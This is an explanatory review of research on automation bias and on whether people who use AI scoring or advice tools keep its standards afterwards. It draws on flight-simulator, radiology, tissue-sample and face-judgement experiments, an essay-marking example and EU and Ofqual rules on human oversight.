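# Automation bias and spillover: do people adopt AI standards after working with AI tools?

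## What would it mean for a person to adopt a machine's standards?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of checking it oneself, and so to repeat the aid's errors or miss what it misses. The term comes from 1990s research on aircraft cockpits and now applies to anyone who uses software that scores, flags or recommends, such as a doctor with a scan reader or a recruiter with a CV filter. It describes what people do while the advice is in front of them. It is less clear whether people who have worked with an AI tool for months keep judging by its standards after they stop using it, and whether their colleagues pick up those standards from them.

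Suppose a secondary-school English teacher has sixty essays on *Macbeth* to mark out of ten, with five as a pass. Her school's AI system suggests a score for each one, but she reads every essay herself and decides the final mark. The system gives high scores to smooth, tidy prose and low scores to essays that argue well in clumsy sentences, while she has always tended to do the opposite. Working with the system could have four different effects, which people often confuse.

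A grader reads an essay that is fluent but has little substance. On her own, she would give it a four, but the system suggests seven, and she enters seven. This is *following*, which means accepting the machine's advice on the case at hand. She may have done it because she trusts the tool, or because it was late and she had forty essays left to grade. Either way, she may still think the essay deserves a four.

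The next evening the system is down, and she gives another smooth, empty essay a six on her own. If she would have given it a four before the tool arrived, and the tool caused the difference, this is *carry-over*, an effect of the machine's judgements on the judgements the same person later makes without it.

A month later she marks short stories, which the system has never scored. If she now gives polish more weight there too, that is *generalisation*, meaning carry-over to kinds of case on which the machine never gave advice. Generalisation is a stronger claim than plain carry-over, because a habit specific to *Macbeth* essays cannot explain it, so she must have picked up a broader idea of good writing.

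Suppose a teacher who uses the tool hands round some of her marked essays at a department meeting to show what a seven looks like, and a colleague who has never used it adjusts his own marking to match. The system's scores have now influenced someone it never advised. This is an example of *spillover*, which is any effect of a machine's judgements on human judgements that the machine did not advise on. Spillover can occur between people, as it does here, or within one person, as in carry-over and generalisation. Following is not a form of spillover, because it involves judgements that the machine did advise on.

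None of these effects guarantees another. The teacher can follow the tool all term without changing her own opinion of any essay. She can also overrule it every time and yet, after reading several hundred suggested scores, come to think of seven as an ordinary mark. A high rate of following is therefore weak evidence of carry-over, and researchers can't rule out carry-over just because the rate is low.

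### Thresholds and weights

A *standard* is the rule a person judges by, and it has two parts. The *threshold* is how good or strong a case must be before the person passes, flags or approves it. The *weights* are how much each feature of a case counts in the judgement, such as how much an essay's argument counts relative to its polish. Few teachers could write down their own weights, but an observer could work them out from enough of their marks.

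Either part can change without the other. Suppose the tool is just more generous than the teacher. After a term of using it, she passes essays that she would once have failed, but she would still rank all sixty in the same order. Only her threshold between fail and pass has changed, which affects the pupils near it.

Suppose instead that the tool is no more generous than she is, and its scores differ from hers only in rising more with polish. After a term of using it, she passes as many essays as before and her average mark is the same, but she ranks some smooth, thin essays higher and some awkward, clever ones lower. A head of department who looked only at her averages would miss this change of weights. Yet a pupil who thinks well but writes stiffly, perhaps because English is a second language, can lose marks on every essay because of it.

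Both parts may well move together, and separating them requires numerical measures. A person's judgment can also get worse without their adopting a new standard. A teacher who is out of practice, for example, may mark less consistently, giving seven to one essay and five to another very like it. Her marks vary more, but they don't shift in any particular direction or move closer to the machine's.

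A machine's "standard" is the threshold and weights that a person would need to give the same scores. Engineers sometimes choose these. *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's working paper for England's exams regulator, Ofqual, contrasts older scoring engines, whose designers control which features count, with systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. With the newer systems, nobody can tell without investigation whether the marks depend on features that matter to the exam, and the same answer may get a different mark the second time. The teacher could therefore adopt weights that no one at the school or the software company chose.

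### Automation bias and anchoring

Psychologists already had names for two ways in which a suggested score can bend a mark while it is on the screen.

The phrase "automation bias" goes back to Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. They and their colleagues used it in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), which discusses flight computers that plan routes and diagnose faults. *Automation Bias* (1998), also by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described the bias as a recently documented factor and defined it as the errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut).

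Skitka describes two kinds of these errors in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on one stage of the work. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. It is an omission error if a pupil copies a paragraph from a study guide, the system doesn't flag it, and the teacher misses a change of voice she would normally have caught. The seven she entered for the empty essay is a commission error, because the emptiness was visible on the page. Following the aid is not in itself an error, since a teacher who accepts a correct score gives the right mark.

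Skitka notes that commission errors are logically possible only when people have an aid to follow. Once the teacher has switched off the tool, she has no advice to accept, so if she still overrates the smooth essay, "automation bias" is the wrong term for her error.

*Anchoring* happens when a number or answer a person has already seen pulls their own estimate toward it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), described how people often reach an estimate by adjusting an initial value, usually too little, so different starting points lead to different answers. A teacher has anchored if she would have given an essay a four on her own but gives it a six after seeing the suggested seven and thinking it too high. Unlike someone who enters the seven without reading the essay, she has done her own checking, and her standard may be unchanged. A number still fresh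 in her mind might even affect the mark she gives the next essay by herself, which would look like a new standard but might fade by the next day.

Concern about people who supervise machines predates the work of Mosier and Skitka. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants under automatic control, where the operator's remaining job is to monitor the system and take over when it fails. She observed that designers installed the automatic system because it did the job better than the operator, yet they asked the operator to check it. A computer can weigh more variables, faster, than a person can retrace, so the operator can only judge at a more general level whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this task impossible because, if the computer is there to make up for inadequate human judgement, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which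 of its decisions to accept.

A teacher using the essay tool is in a similar position. She judges whether its score of seven looks about right rather than working out the score herself. Her judgment depends on her threshold and her weights, which months of using the tool may have altered.

### Why it matters for human review

Human review is the usual safeguard on AI decisions, and regulators rely on it. In January, Ofqual (2026) restated that AI must not be the only marker of a regulated qualification in England, such as a GCSE or an A level. Williamson gives the requirement for human judgement as one reason, and treats how much human involvement is enough as an open question.

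The European Union's AI Act has more detailed oversight rules for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (the Act uses the term), and disregard or override the output. The Commission's *Education and vocational training* guidance classes a system as high-risk if it proposes grades for work that counts towards a final evaluation, so the *Macbeth* tool would qualify if these marks go into the year's result. The duties are not yet in force. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reported that the EU had postponed them for this group of systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

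A reviewer catches a machine's error only when her judgement differs from the machine's output. The two may match because she did not look, which is the failure named in Article 14. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the result as an erosion of the user's ability to meaningfully control the system. But her judgement may also match the output because she looked carefully and now judges as the machine does. Awareness of automation bias is not much help to a teacher who reads the smooth essay closely and sincerely thinks it worth a seven, because she sees no reason to use her power to override the machine.

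Adding a second reviewer helps only if that person has kept a different standard. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed, Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Two people who have used the same matching software for years could have learned the same standard from it.

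The Act's categories also depend on a tool's influence over the decision at hand, which is narrower than its influence on the person deciding. The Commission's guidance treats some tools as exempt from the high-risk rules because they only review decisions that people have already made. One example is a system that analyses a university's past admissions decisions to improve future ones. Nobody can follow such a tool in the sense used here, since it gives no advice on a live case, but it is meant to change later judgements.

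Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. A teacher who has marked unaided for ten years has an old standard to drift away from, and perhaps to return to. But a newly qualified teacher whose first thousand essays all came with a suggested score may never have formed a standard independent of the tool's. A before-and-after comparison could not show the tool's effect on her marking, because she has no earlier unaided marks.

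Adopting a better standard would be a gain. Exam boards already work to replace markers' private standards with a common one. Williamson describes how markers are trained to apply a mark scheme consistently, a process known as standardisation, and lists improved consistency among the reasons for using AI in marking. Perhaps the teacher had always undervalued clear organisation, which the mark scheme rewards, and learned to see it by using the tool for a term. Her pupils would then get fairer marks, and most people would say she had learned something. Whether the change is a gain depends on whether the new weights fit what the essay is meant to test. The risks Williamson lists include a narrowing of what is tested and a loss of expertise as people mark less.

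Even a good standard causes a problem when the reviewer got it from the system under review. An obvious way to test a marking tool is to measure how closely it agrees with human markers. Agreement rises if the tool improves, but also if the markers drift towards it. Williamson notes that agreement with human marks is not enough to establish that a system's marks are valid. Drift is another reason to doubt that it is. By the summer, the teacher's marks and the system's might match on nearly all sixty essays. To find out whether her marking or the system's had changed, the school would need marks she gave before the tool arrived, or marks from someone whom neither the tool nor its users had influenced.

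## Why do people follow a machine's advice, and when do they resist it?

Advice-following is easier to study than spillover, because an experimenter can plant wrong advice and count how often people take it. Psychologists began doing this with cockpit displays in the 1990s, and economists and computer scientists have since done it with forecasts and medical scans. Their results seem to conflict. In some experiments people follow a machine even when they have better information in front of them, and in others they reject advice that would have improved their answers.

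### The flight-simulator experiment

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared the errors people made in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to Skitka's report to NASA, 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to stay aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press the correct button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times.

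Half the students had an aid that announced each event and gave instructions for responding to it. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss things or be wrong, and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid then missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

The six silent events tested for omission errors. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The six wrong instructions tested for commission errors. Students followed an average of 3.92 (65%), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

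The omission result is stronger evidence than the 65% figure because both groups faced the same events and only one had an aid. The 65% figure has no comparison group, since students without an aid had no instructions to obey.

Over the whole session, the aid helped. By Skitka's figures, the aided students responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events and the unaided students to 83.7. The aided group was ahead by about eleven on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and behind by about six on the twelve where it failed. The statement in the paper's abstract that people without the aid outperformed those with it applies only to those twelve events. A school that looked only at overall accuracy would see an improvement and could easily miss the new errors.

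Professional pilots did no better in a related trial. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the warning system falsely reported an engine fire while pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire, almost all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so they knew the rule but did not apply it.

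### Why people defer

People may follow a machine's advice because checking it takes effort. "People like to take short cuts," Skitka told Aviation Today. If that is the main cause, most people who obey a wrong instruction haven't looked at the gauges. Another possibility is that they look, see that the gauges contradict the computer, and believe the computer anyway.

Skitka tried to separate these possibilities with a written scenario in which participants didn't have to search for information. Seventy students imagined flying a plane with a damaged engine. The computer told them to shut down engine one, while the gauges showed that engine two was failing. For each of the 18 choices each student made, the experimenters stated how often the computer and the gauges were right. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, which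 indicates no overall preference, and students generally followed whichever source was more reliable. A similar scenario about an overheating car gave an average of −0.01.

Skitka concluded that people commit these errors because they fail to check. This is plausible, but the students in the written scenario had no joystick to hold and no time pressure. Someone dealing with both might glance at a gauge without taking in what it shows. The simulator results also complicate the idea that people rely on an aid to save effort. Students with the aid rated the task as just as difficult as the others did and reported trying just as hard, so any short cuts they took did not make the task feel easier.

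A second explanation is that people turn their attention to other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments and proposed a single model, based on attention, for both automation bias and complacency. Complacency is the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough, and researchers had until then mostly treated it separately from automation bias. The review found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. On this view, a student watches the joystick target because the aid is already monitoring the gauges. This is a sensible way to divide attention if the aid nearly always works, and it causes problems only when the aid fails.

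A shift of attention away from the gauges easily explains omission errors. It explains commission errors less well, since a wrong instruction about a gauge should draw the eye to that gauge. In Skitka's data, the aided students also kept to the moving target no better than the unaided ones, which is awkward for this explanation. If they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, it did not measurably improve their flying.

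A third possible explanation is trust, because a machine that starts well gives people a reason to stop checking it. But the students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they guessed that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94% (88 of 94). They still obeyed most of the incorrect ones.

The correlations give slightly more support to trust as an explanation. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds (the correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.59 for commissions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). In Skitka's table, students who thought the aid was wrong more often also made fewer errors, but in her text the students who thought it most reliable made the fewest. Even if the table is correct, doubting the aid could be either a cause or a result of making fewer errors, because people who check the gauges will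 catch more of the aid's mistakes. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the aid working well at first, because its failures were spread over all eight flights.

The last explanation is shared responsibility. People clap less loudly in a crowd than alone, and psychologists call this loss of individual effort social loafing. Skitka and her colleagues suggested that people may treat a computer as a teammate and loaf in the same way. Students' agreement that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" had the strongest correlation with commission errors, at 0.66. But the students answered after flying, and anyone who had just missed several events had a motive to say that watching for them was the computer's job.

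A second experiment in the same report tested the idea further. Skitka had 48 students fly alone with the aid and another 48 fly with a human co-pilot, who shared the monitoring and also did multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many errors as the students who flew alone. Loafing on a shared job would have added errors, while having a second person watching would have prevented some, so the two effects may have cancelled out, or neither may have been large.

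The evidence that people fail to check a machine's advice is stronger than the evidence on why they don't. The causes can also reinforce one another. For example, a teacher with forty essays left to mark has little attention to spare, and is using a tool that was right about the last twenty and that the head of department approved.

### Measuring the pull of advice

A student in the simulator either pressed the button or didn't. A mark out of ten can move part of the way, and for numerical judgements like this researchers use a measure called the *weight of advice*:

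weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the teacher gives an essay a four before seeing the system's score. She then sees that the system suggests a seven and changes her score to five. Her weight of advice is (5 − 4) ÷ (7 − 4), or one third, because she moved a third of the way toward the system's score. A weight of zero would mean that she kept her own score, and a weight of one that she adopted the system's. A negative weight would mean that she moved away from the advice. If the system had also suggested a four, the formula would divide by zero, so researchers can't use this measure when the teacher's first score matches the system's.

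The measure requires people to make an estimate before they see the advice. Many real tools show their score alongside the case, so users never make one of their own first.

The right weight to give advice also depends on how good the advice is. If the teacher and the system are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, she does best by moving halfway toward the system's score. If the system's scores are noise, she should ignore them. A weight of one third is too low in the first case and too high in the second, so we can't call someone over-reliant or under-reliant without knowing how good the advice was.

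### Aversion and appreciation

The opposite of automation bias is usually called algorithm aversion, the name Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave it in a 2015 paper. In their five studies, participants chose whether to tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical algorithm or of a human. Those who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers attributed this to people losing confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same error.

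Logg, Minson and Moore found nearly the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They asked people to make an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or the popularity of a song, then showed them advice. People moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference shrank when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

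The two papers conflict less than their titles do. Most people in Logg's experiments hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas Dietvorst's participants turned against an algorithm after watching it get things wrong. This may also help explain why automation bias persists even when a machine makes mistakes. An error can only put people off if they notice it, and people who don't check often won't. The teacher who skims the essay and enters the suggested seven never finds out that it deserved a four.

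### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Professionals at work are a harder test than students. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. For each patient, a radiologist estimated the probability of various conditions and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, probabilities from an AI called CheXpert, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy by the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

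The AI, CheXpert, dates from 2019 but was still more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Copying it would have improved most of their readings. Seeing its probabilities narrowed the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did help them.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much each source of information counted. Their model works in odds, where a 20% chance is odds of one to four:

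log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from own reading)

Someone who used both sources perfectly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI (*b*) and 0.88 for their own reading (*d*). Suppose a radiologist's own reading gives a 20% chance of disease, or odds of one to four, and the AI provides new evidence that should multiply those odds by nine. The correct probability is then 69% (odds of nine to four), but a radiologist with the estimated weights would say 34%.

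Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*. They use "automation bias" for the reverse, giving the AI's judgment more weight than one's own. Their definition is narrower than the usual one, and a radiologist who gives the AI little weight on average can still copy a wrong reading from it.

Giving the AI too little weight does not explain why it made these radiologists worse in some cases. A radiologist who merely under-uses good evidence still moves in the right direction, only not far enough, so she should never end up worse off. According to the model that fitted best, the radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, when both came from the same X-ray.

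Suppose one patient in ten has a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, while the AI's estimate is 30%. Since 30% is well above one in ten, she treats it as extra evidence of disease and, with the estimated weights, raises her own estimate to 59%. But the AI's estimate is probably based on the shadow she has already counted, and it is lower than hers, so she should probably have lowered her estimate. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the real radiologists also raised their estimates on average, although correct use of both sources would have lowered them.

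Gains and losses therefore cancel out in the average. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. It helped radiologists who were uncertain and hurt those who had confidently, and usually correctly, concluded that nothing was there. Of the individual radiologists, 48% improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases would be better handled by either the radiologist or the AI alone than by the two together.

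One group of 33 radiologists read every patient four times, at least two weeks apart. Seeing an AI probability in an earlier session did not shift their later readings of that patient toward it, so any influence it had on the case had worn off.

### Advice from several AIs

People increasingly ask more than one AI the same question. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how this affects people's answers in an online experiment with 348 participants in Japan. Each participant made 50 yes-or-no predictions of one of three kinds: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. They gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again.

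The advisers were simple statistical models called decision trees, each right 70% of the time. The language model GPT-4o only wrote out their reasons in ordinary prose. The experiment is therefore better evidence about advice that reads like a chatbot's than about advice a chatbot produces itself.

Three AIs led to more accurate answers than one on the income and dating questions, and five brought no further gain. Whether the AIs agreed mattered more than how many there were. On the income questions, people who disagreed with a panel of three switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was unanimous and 44% when it split two to one. In panels of five, a single dissenter cut switching from 67% to 38% on the reoffending questions and from 65% to 42% on the dating questions. When Tsuchiya and Baba gave the AIs faces, names and a chatty tone, people did not rely on them more.

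Agreement was a reasonable cue because unanimous panels were usually right. But all the decision trees had learned from the same 500 cases, so five matching answers were weaker evidence than five independent opinions. Treating them as independent repeats the radiologists' second mistake on a larger scale.

Tsuchiya and Baba also recorded how people responded to good and bad advice. In each cell below, the first figure is how often people who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one, and the second is how often people who started with a right answer switched to the AI's wrong one. For panels, the AI's answer means the panel's majority answer.

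| Task | One AI | Three AIs, unanimous | Three AIs, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 59% / 51% | 90% / 79% | 46% / 40% |
| Reoffending | 36% / 27% | 54% / 58% | 31% / 25% |
| Dating | 42% / 44% | 59% / 68% | 37% / 35% |

The figures for unanimous panels that were wrong come from few cases and vary a lot between people. Still, the two numbers in every cell are close. People followed advice more in some situations than in others, but they followed bad advice almost as readily as good advice.

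### How the same person can rely too much and too little

On the income questions, people working with one AI rejected 41% of the advice that would have corrected them and accepted 51% of the advice that would have misled them. They relied on the AI both too little and too much on the same task. This happens when people can't tell good advice from bad. Persuading them to trust the AI more would correct some of their mistakes but also cause new ones.

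Whether people follow a machine's advice also depends on the task. In the same experiment, participants switched less on reoffending than on income. Several wrote that they could not let an AI take responsibility on reoffending, whereas the AI seemed more knowledgeable about income. Essay marking resembles both tasks, since it produces a number but also calls for taste and affects a pupil's future. The simulator and radiology results do not establish how often teachers accept a wrong score, so evidence from marking itself is needed.

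Confidence also matters, but people's own confidence is an imperfect guide to when they should follow the AI. An unsure radiologist has more to gain from the AI than a confident one, but an uncertain AI prediction can lead a confident radiologist to abandon a correct reading. Both can be true even if radiologists give the AI little weight on average.

The type of error matters most in reconciling these experiments. The radiologists and the people in the weight-of-advice experiments always had a number or an answer they could dispute, but an omission error occurs when the system gives people nothing to dispute. A teacher might discount every score the system suggests and still miss a copied paragraph that it did not flag, and her low weight of advice would not reflect that error.

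## Does a machine's bias stay in people's own judgements?

Most experiments on whether people follow a machine's advice end when the advice does. To test whether the machine's bias carries over, researchers have to remove the machine, or at least record people's judgements before they see its answer, and check whether people still make its characteristic mistakes. Two teams have done this in the laboratory. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, psychologists at the University of Deusto in Bilbao, switched the AI off partway through a task. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, at University College London, mostly left it on but had people answer before seeing its response.

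### The tissue-sample experiments

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, invented a disease called Lindsay Syndrome and asked people to diagnose it from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a square of 2,500 cells, some dark pink and some light yellow. A sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive, and a sample with more light cells was negative. (Half the participants learned the opposite rule, in case people favour one colour, but it is simpler to describe the experiments as if everyone had learned this one.)

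The samples had between 20% and 80% dark cells. A 40/60 sample had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, so it was negative. People had to judge these samples more carefully than the 20/80 ones, but those working alone got only about 6% of them wrong.

The "AI" was a set of labels the researchers had fixed in advance. In Experiment 1, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples each, and about half of the students saw a label reading "positive" or "negative" above every sample. The labels were right for 50 samples and wrong for all ten of the 40/60 samples. None of those ten appeared in the first ten trials, so the students had some reason to trust the AI before it failed. Students with the labels misclassified 2.21 of the ten on average, compared with 0.69 for students without them. This result shows students following labels they could see, on a task that people could do almost perfectly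 by themselves.

Experiment 2 added an unaided test. After the same 60 samples, 199 people recruited online classified another 25 without AI labels. With the labels, the AI-assisted group got 35% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 6% for the group that never had them. In the unaided test, the error rates were 18% and 5%. The gap between the groups therefore shrank from 29 points to 13, a little under half its original size. The AI-assisted group's unaided error rate had a standard deviation of 31 points, which means some people repeated the AI's mistake often while many others hardly repeated it at all.

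The 197 people in Experiment 3 classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 alone. Some used the AI first and others used it second, and the screen showed whether it was on. People who started with the AI misclassified 37% of the 40/60 samples while it was on and 33% after it went off, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

Carry-over was therefore much stronger in Experiment 3 than in Experiment 2. The AI was wrong about ten samples in both, but there were only 40 samples in Experiment 3, compared with 60 in Experiment 2. This may explain the difference, because people in Experiment 3 saw the mistaken pattern in a larger share of samples and had fewer correct labels to compare it with.

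Practising alone first did not make people harder to mislead, although Vicente and Matute had hoped it would. People who did so got 7% of the 40/60 samples wrong alone and 37% wrong with the AI, the same rate as people who had started with it. This result covers only how often people followed the AI while using it. The group never worked alone again afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether earlier practice protects people from carry-over.

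In Experiment 2, 58% of the assisted group said they had detected errors in the AI's advice, as did about 81% of all participants in Experiment 3. The paper does not give separate error rates for those who noticed, so they may have resisted the AI better than the others. But people can notice that a tool is sometimes wrong without working out that it is wrong about one particular kind of case. A teacher could say that her marking tool "makes mistakes" without having realised that it overrates smooth prose.

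### The same task with medical students

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, used the design of Experiment 2 with 86 first- and third-year medical students, who might be expected to take even an invented diagnosis more seriously. The students received no feedback during the task on whether their answers were right.

The table shows the results of the experiments that included an unaided test. The figures in brackets are for people who had not used the AI. The last column covers samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which appeared only in the unaided phase. The rule gives no answer for these 50/50 samples, so the column shows how often people classified them the way the AI had wrongly classified the 40/60 ones.

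| Experiment | 40/60 errors with the AI | 40/60 errors after the AI | 50/50 samples classified the AI's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, Experiment 2 | 35% (6%) | 18% (5%) | 58% (43%) |
| Vicente and Matute, Experiment 3 | 37% (7%) | 33% (7%) | 74% (53%) |
| Vicente and colleagues, medical students | 35% (1%) | 26% (1%) | 76% (39%) |

The medical students carried over most of the AI's error. Students who reported relying on the AI more also made more 40/60 errors after it was removed (a correlation of 0.63).

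Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found the pattern again among people who had received no warning. Their error rate was 35% during the AI phase and 24% afterwards, compared with 6% for people who had never had the AI's help. The effect is clearly repeatable, but all these experiments use the same task and share authors, so they are not independent replications.

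### Had people learned a new threshold?

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. People who had relied on the labels may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new criterion from the AI. The researchers lean towards learning. If people had only needed time, their errors should have decreased during the unaided phase, but in Experiment 3 they did not. A slow readjustment also wouldn't explain why people's answers on the 50/50 samples were skewed in the same direction as the AI's.

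The errors on the other samples are further evidence for learning. A 60/40 sample is as close to half and half as a 40/60 one, so someone who isn't looking properly should misjudge both about equally often. When the assisted groups later worked without the AI, their errors were mostly in one direction. They misjudged 18% of the 40/60 samples in Experiment 2 and 33% in Experiment 3, but only 2% and 1% of the 60/40 samples.

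A changed threshold would have an effect in that direction. The AI labelled samples that were 80%, 70%, 60% or 40% dark as positive, and those that were 30% or 20% dark as negative. A perfectly careful judge would give the same answers by calling a sample positive whenever more than, say, 35% of its cells were dark. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), which uses the medical-student study as an illustration, also notes that the AI's systematic error can be represented as a shifted threshold on the ratio of dark to light cells.

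A person who had adopted this lower threshold would call the 50/50 samples positive too, and would occasionally make mistakes on 30/70 samples, which lie just below the threshold. There is a hint of this in Experiment 3, where people who had used the AI got 5% of the 30/70 samples wrong afterwards, while people who had not yet used it got almost none wrong. The difference is small, but it is hard to explain as copying, because the AI had labelled all the 30/70 samples correctly.

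A new threshold might also explain a benefit that Vicente and colleagues report. On samples other than the 40/60 and 50/50 ones, medical students who had used the AI made almost no errors afterwards, while the other students got 2% wrong. The researchers describe this as a modest training effect from accurate advice. But lowering the threshold to 35% also makes the 60/40 samples easier, because they are much further from the dividing line. The same change may have made the students more accurate on some samples and less accurate on others.

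The 50/50 results count as generalisation, since the AI never gave advice on such samples, but the step is very short. A 50/50 sample lies between a 40/60 and a 60/40 sample, both of which the AI had called positive. Going from essays to short stories would be a much bigger step. The samples also differed in only one feature, the proportion of dark cells, so the experiments can't show whether people adopt the weight a machine gives to different features. For the English teacher, they are evidence that a generous tool could lower her pass mark, but they don't test whether it could teach her to value polish over argument.

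### Judging faces before seeing the AI's answer

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) started from a bias people already had. They showed 50 people sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

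The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new sets as "more sad", a much larger bias than in the human answers. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias.

The exaggeration comes from noise in the human answers, which were right only 63% of the time. If answers had nothing to do with the faces but were "sad" 53% of the time, a network that also answered "sad" at random 53% of the time would match them in only 50.2% of cases (0.53² + 0.47²), while one that always answered "sad" would match 53%. A network trained to make as few errors as possible should therefore give the more common answer every time. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on random answers with this slight bias towards "sad", and it called every set sad. When the network was trained on accurate answers with the same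 slight bias, the bias stayed at 3%.

Next, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of another 300 sets, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. They changed their answer on 33% of the sets where the AI disagreed with them.

People gave their first answer to each set before seeing the AI's response to it, so they could not have been copying. The share of these first answers that were "more sad" rose to an average of 56.3%. It was 50.7% in the first of the six blocks and 61.4% in the last, by which time people had moved about three quarters of the way from their own starting point to the AI's rate. This steady growth also does not look like anchoring on the last answer they had seen, which should have pulled them about as strongly in the first block as in the last.

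These first answers show that the AI's earlier judgements affected people's later ones. But the AI was still in use, and everyone knew its answer was about to appear. Some people may have started to predict what it would say, perhaps to avoid changing their minds. Glickman and Sharot did not test people without the AI after the 300 sets, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the bias would have remained. In the tissue-sample experiments, some of the error disappeared as soon as the labels were removed.

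Picking up the AI's bias may have been reasonable. The faces flashed by, the task was hard, and the AI's answers were the only sign people had of how well they were doing. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from the AI can be considered "perfectly rational" if people regard it as better at the task than they are.

### Was it the AI's answers or its name?

Glickman and Sharot replaced the AI with human partners to test whether other people would have the same influence. Like the network, these partners had learned from the original 50 people's answers, but they did not exaggerate the bias and answered "more sad" about 55% of the time. Participants who worked with them showed no reliable change in their first answers, so boredom or practice cannot explain the rise in the AI group.

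However, the human partners' answers were less biased than the AI's, and participants also knew that they came from people. Two more groups of 50 tested these differences separately. One saw the AI's answers but believed they came from a person, and the other saw human answers but believed they came from an AI. The table's third column shows how often people switched when the partner disagreed, and the last shows the rise in "more sad" first answers compared with working alone.

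| Who gave the answers | Who participants thought gave them | Switched after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Humans | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| AI | A human | 17% | 3.9 points |
| Humans | A human | 11% | 0.9 points |

When the label led people to think they were dealing with an AI, they switched to follow it about a third of the time, whether or not it was one. They did so much less often when they thought it was a person.

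The bias in participants' first answers depended more on the content of the answers they were shown than on whether those answers were labelled as AI or human. The AI's answers increased this bias more than human answers did under either label. Believing that the answers came from an AI made the bias grow faster over the session, although the label's overall effect was not statistically significant.

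People in the top two rows followed the advice equally often, but those who saw the AI's real answers picked up more than twice as much bias.

The AI had more bias to pass on, so the comparison isn't a fair test of human against machine influence in general. It does show two reasons a machine can have more influence. A machine may apply a mistake more consistently than any person would, and people may give its answers more weight because they come from a machine.

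### Biased, noisy and accurate advice

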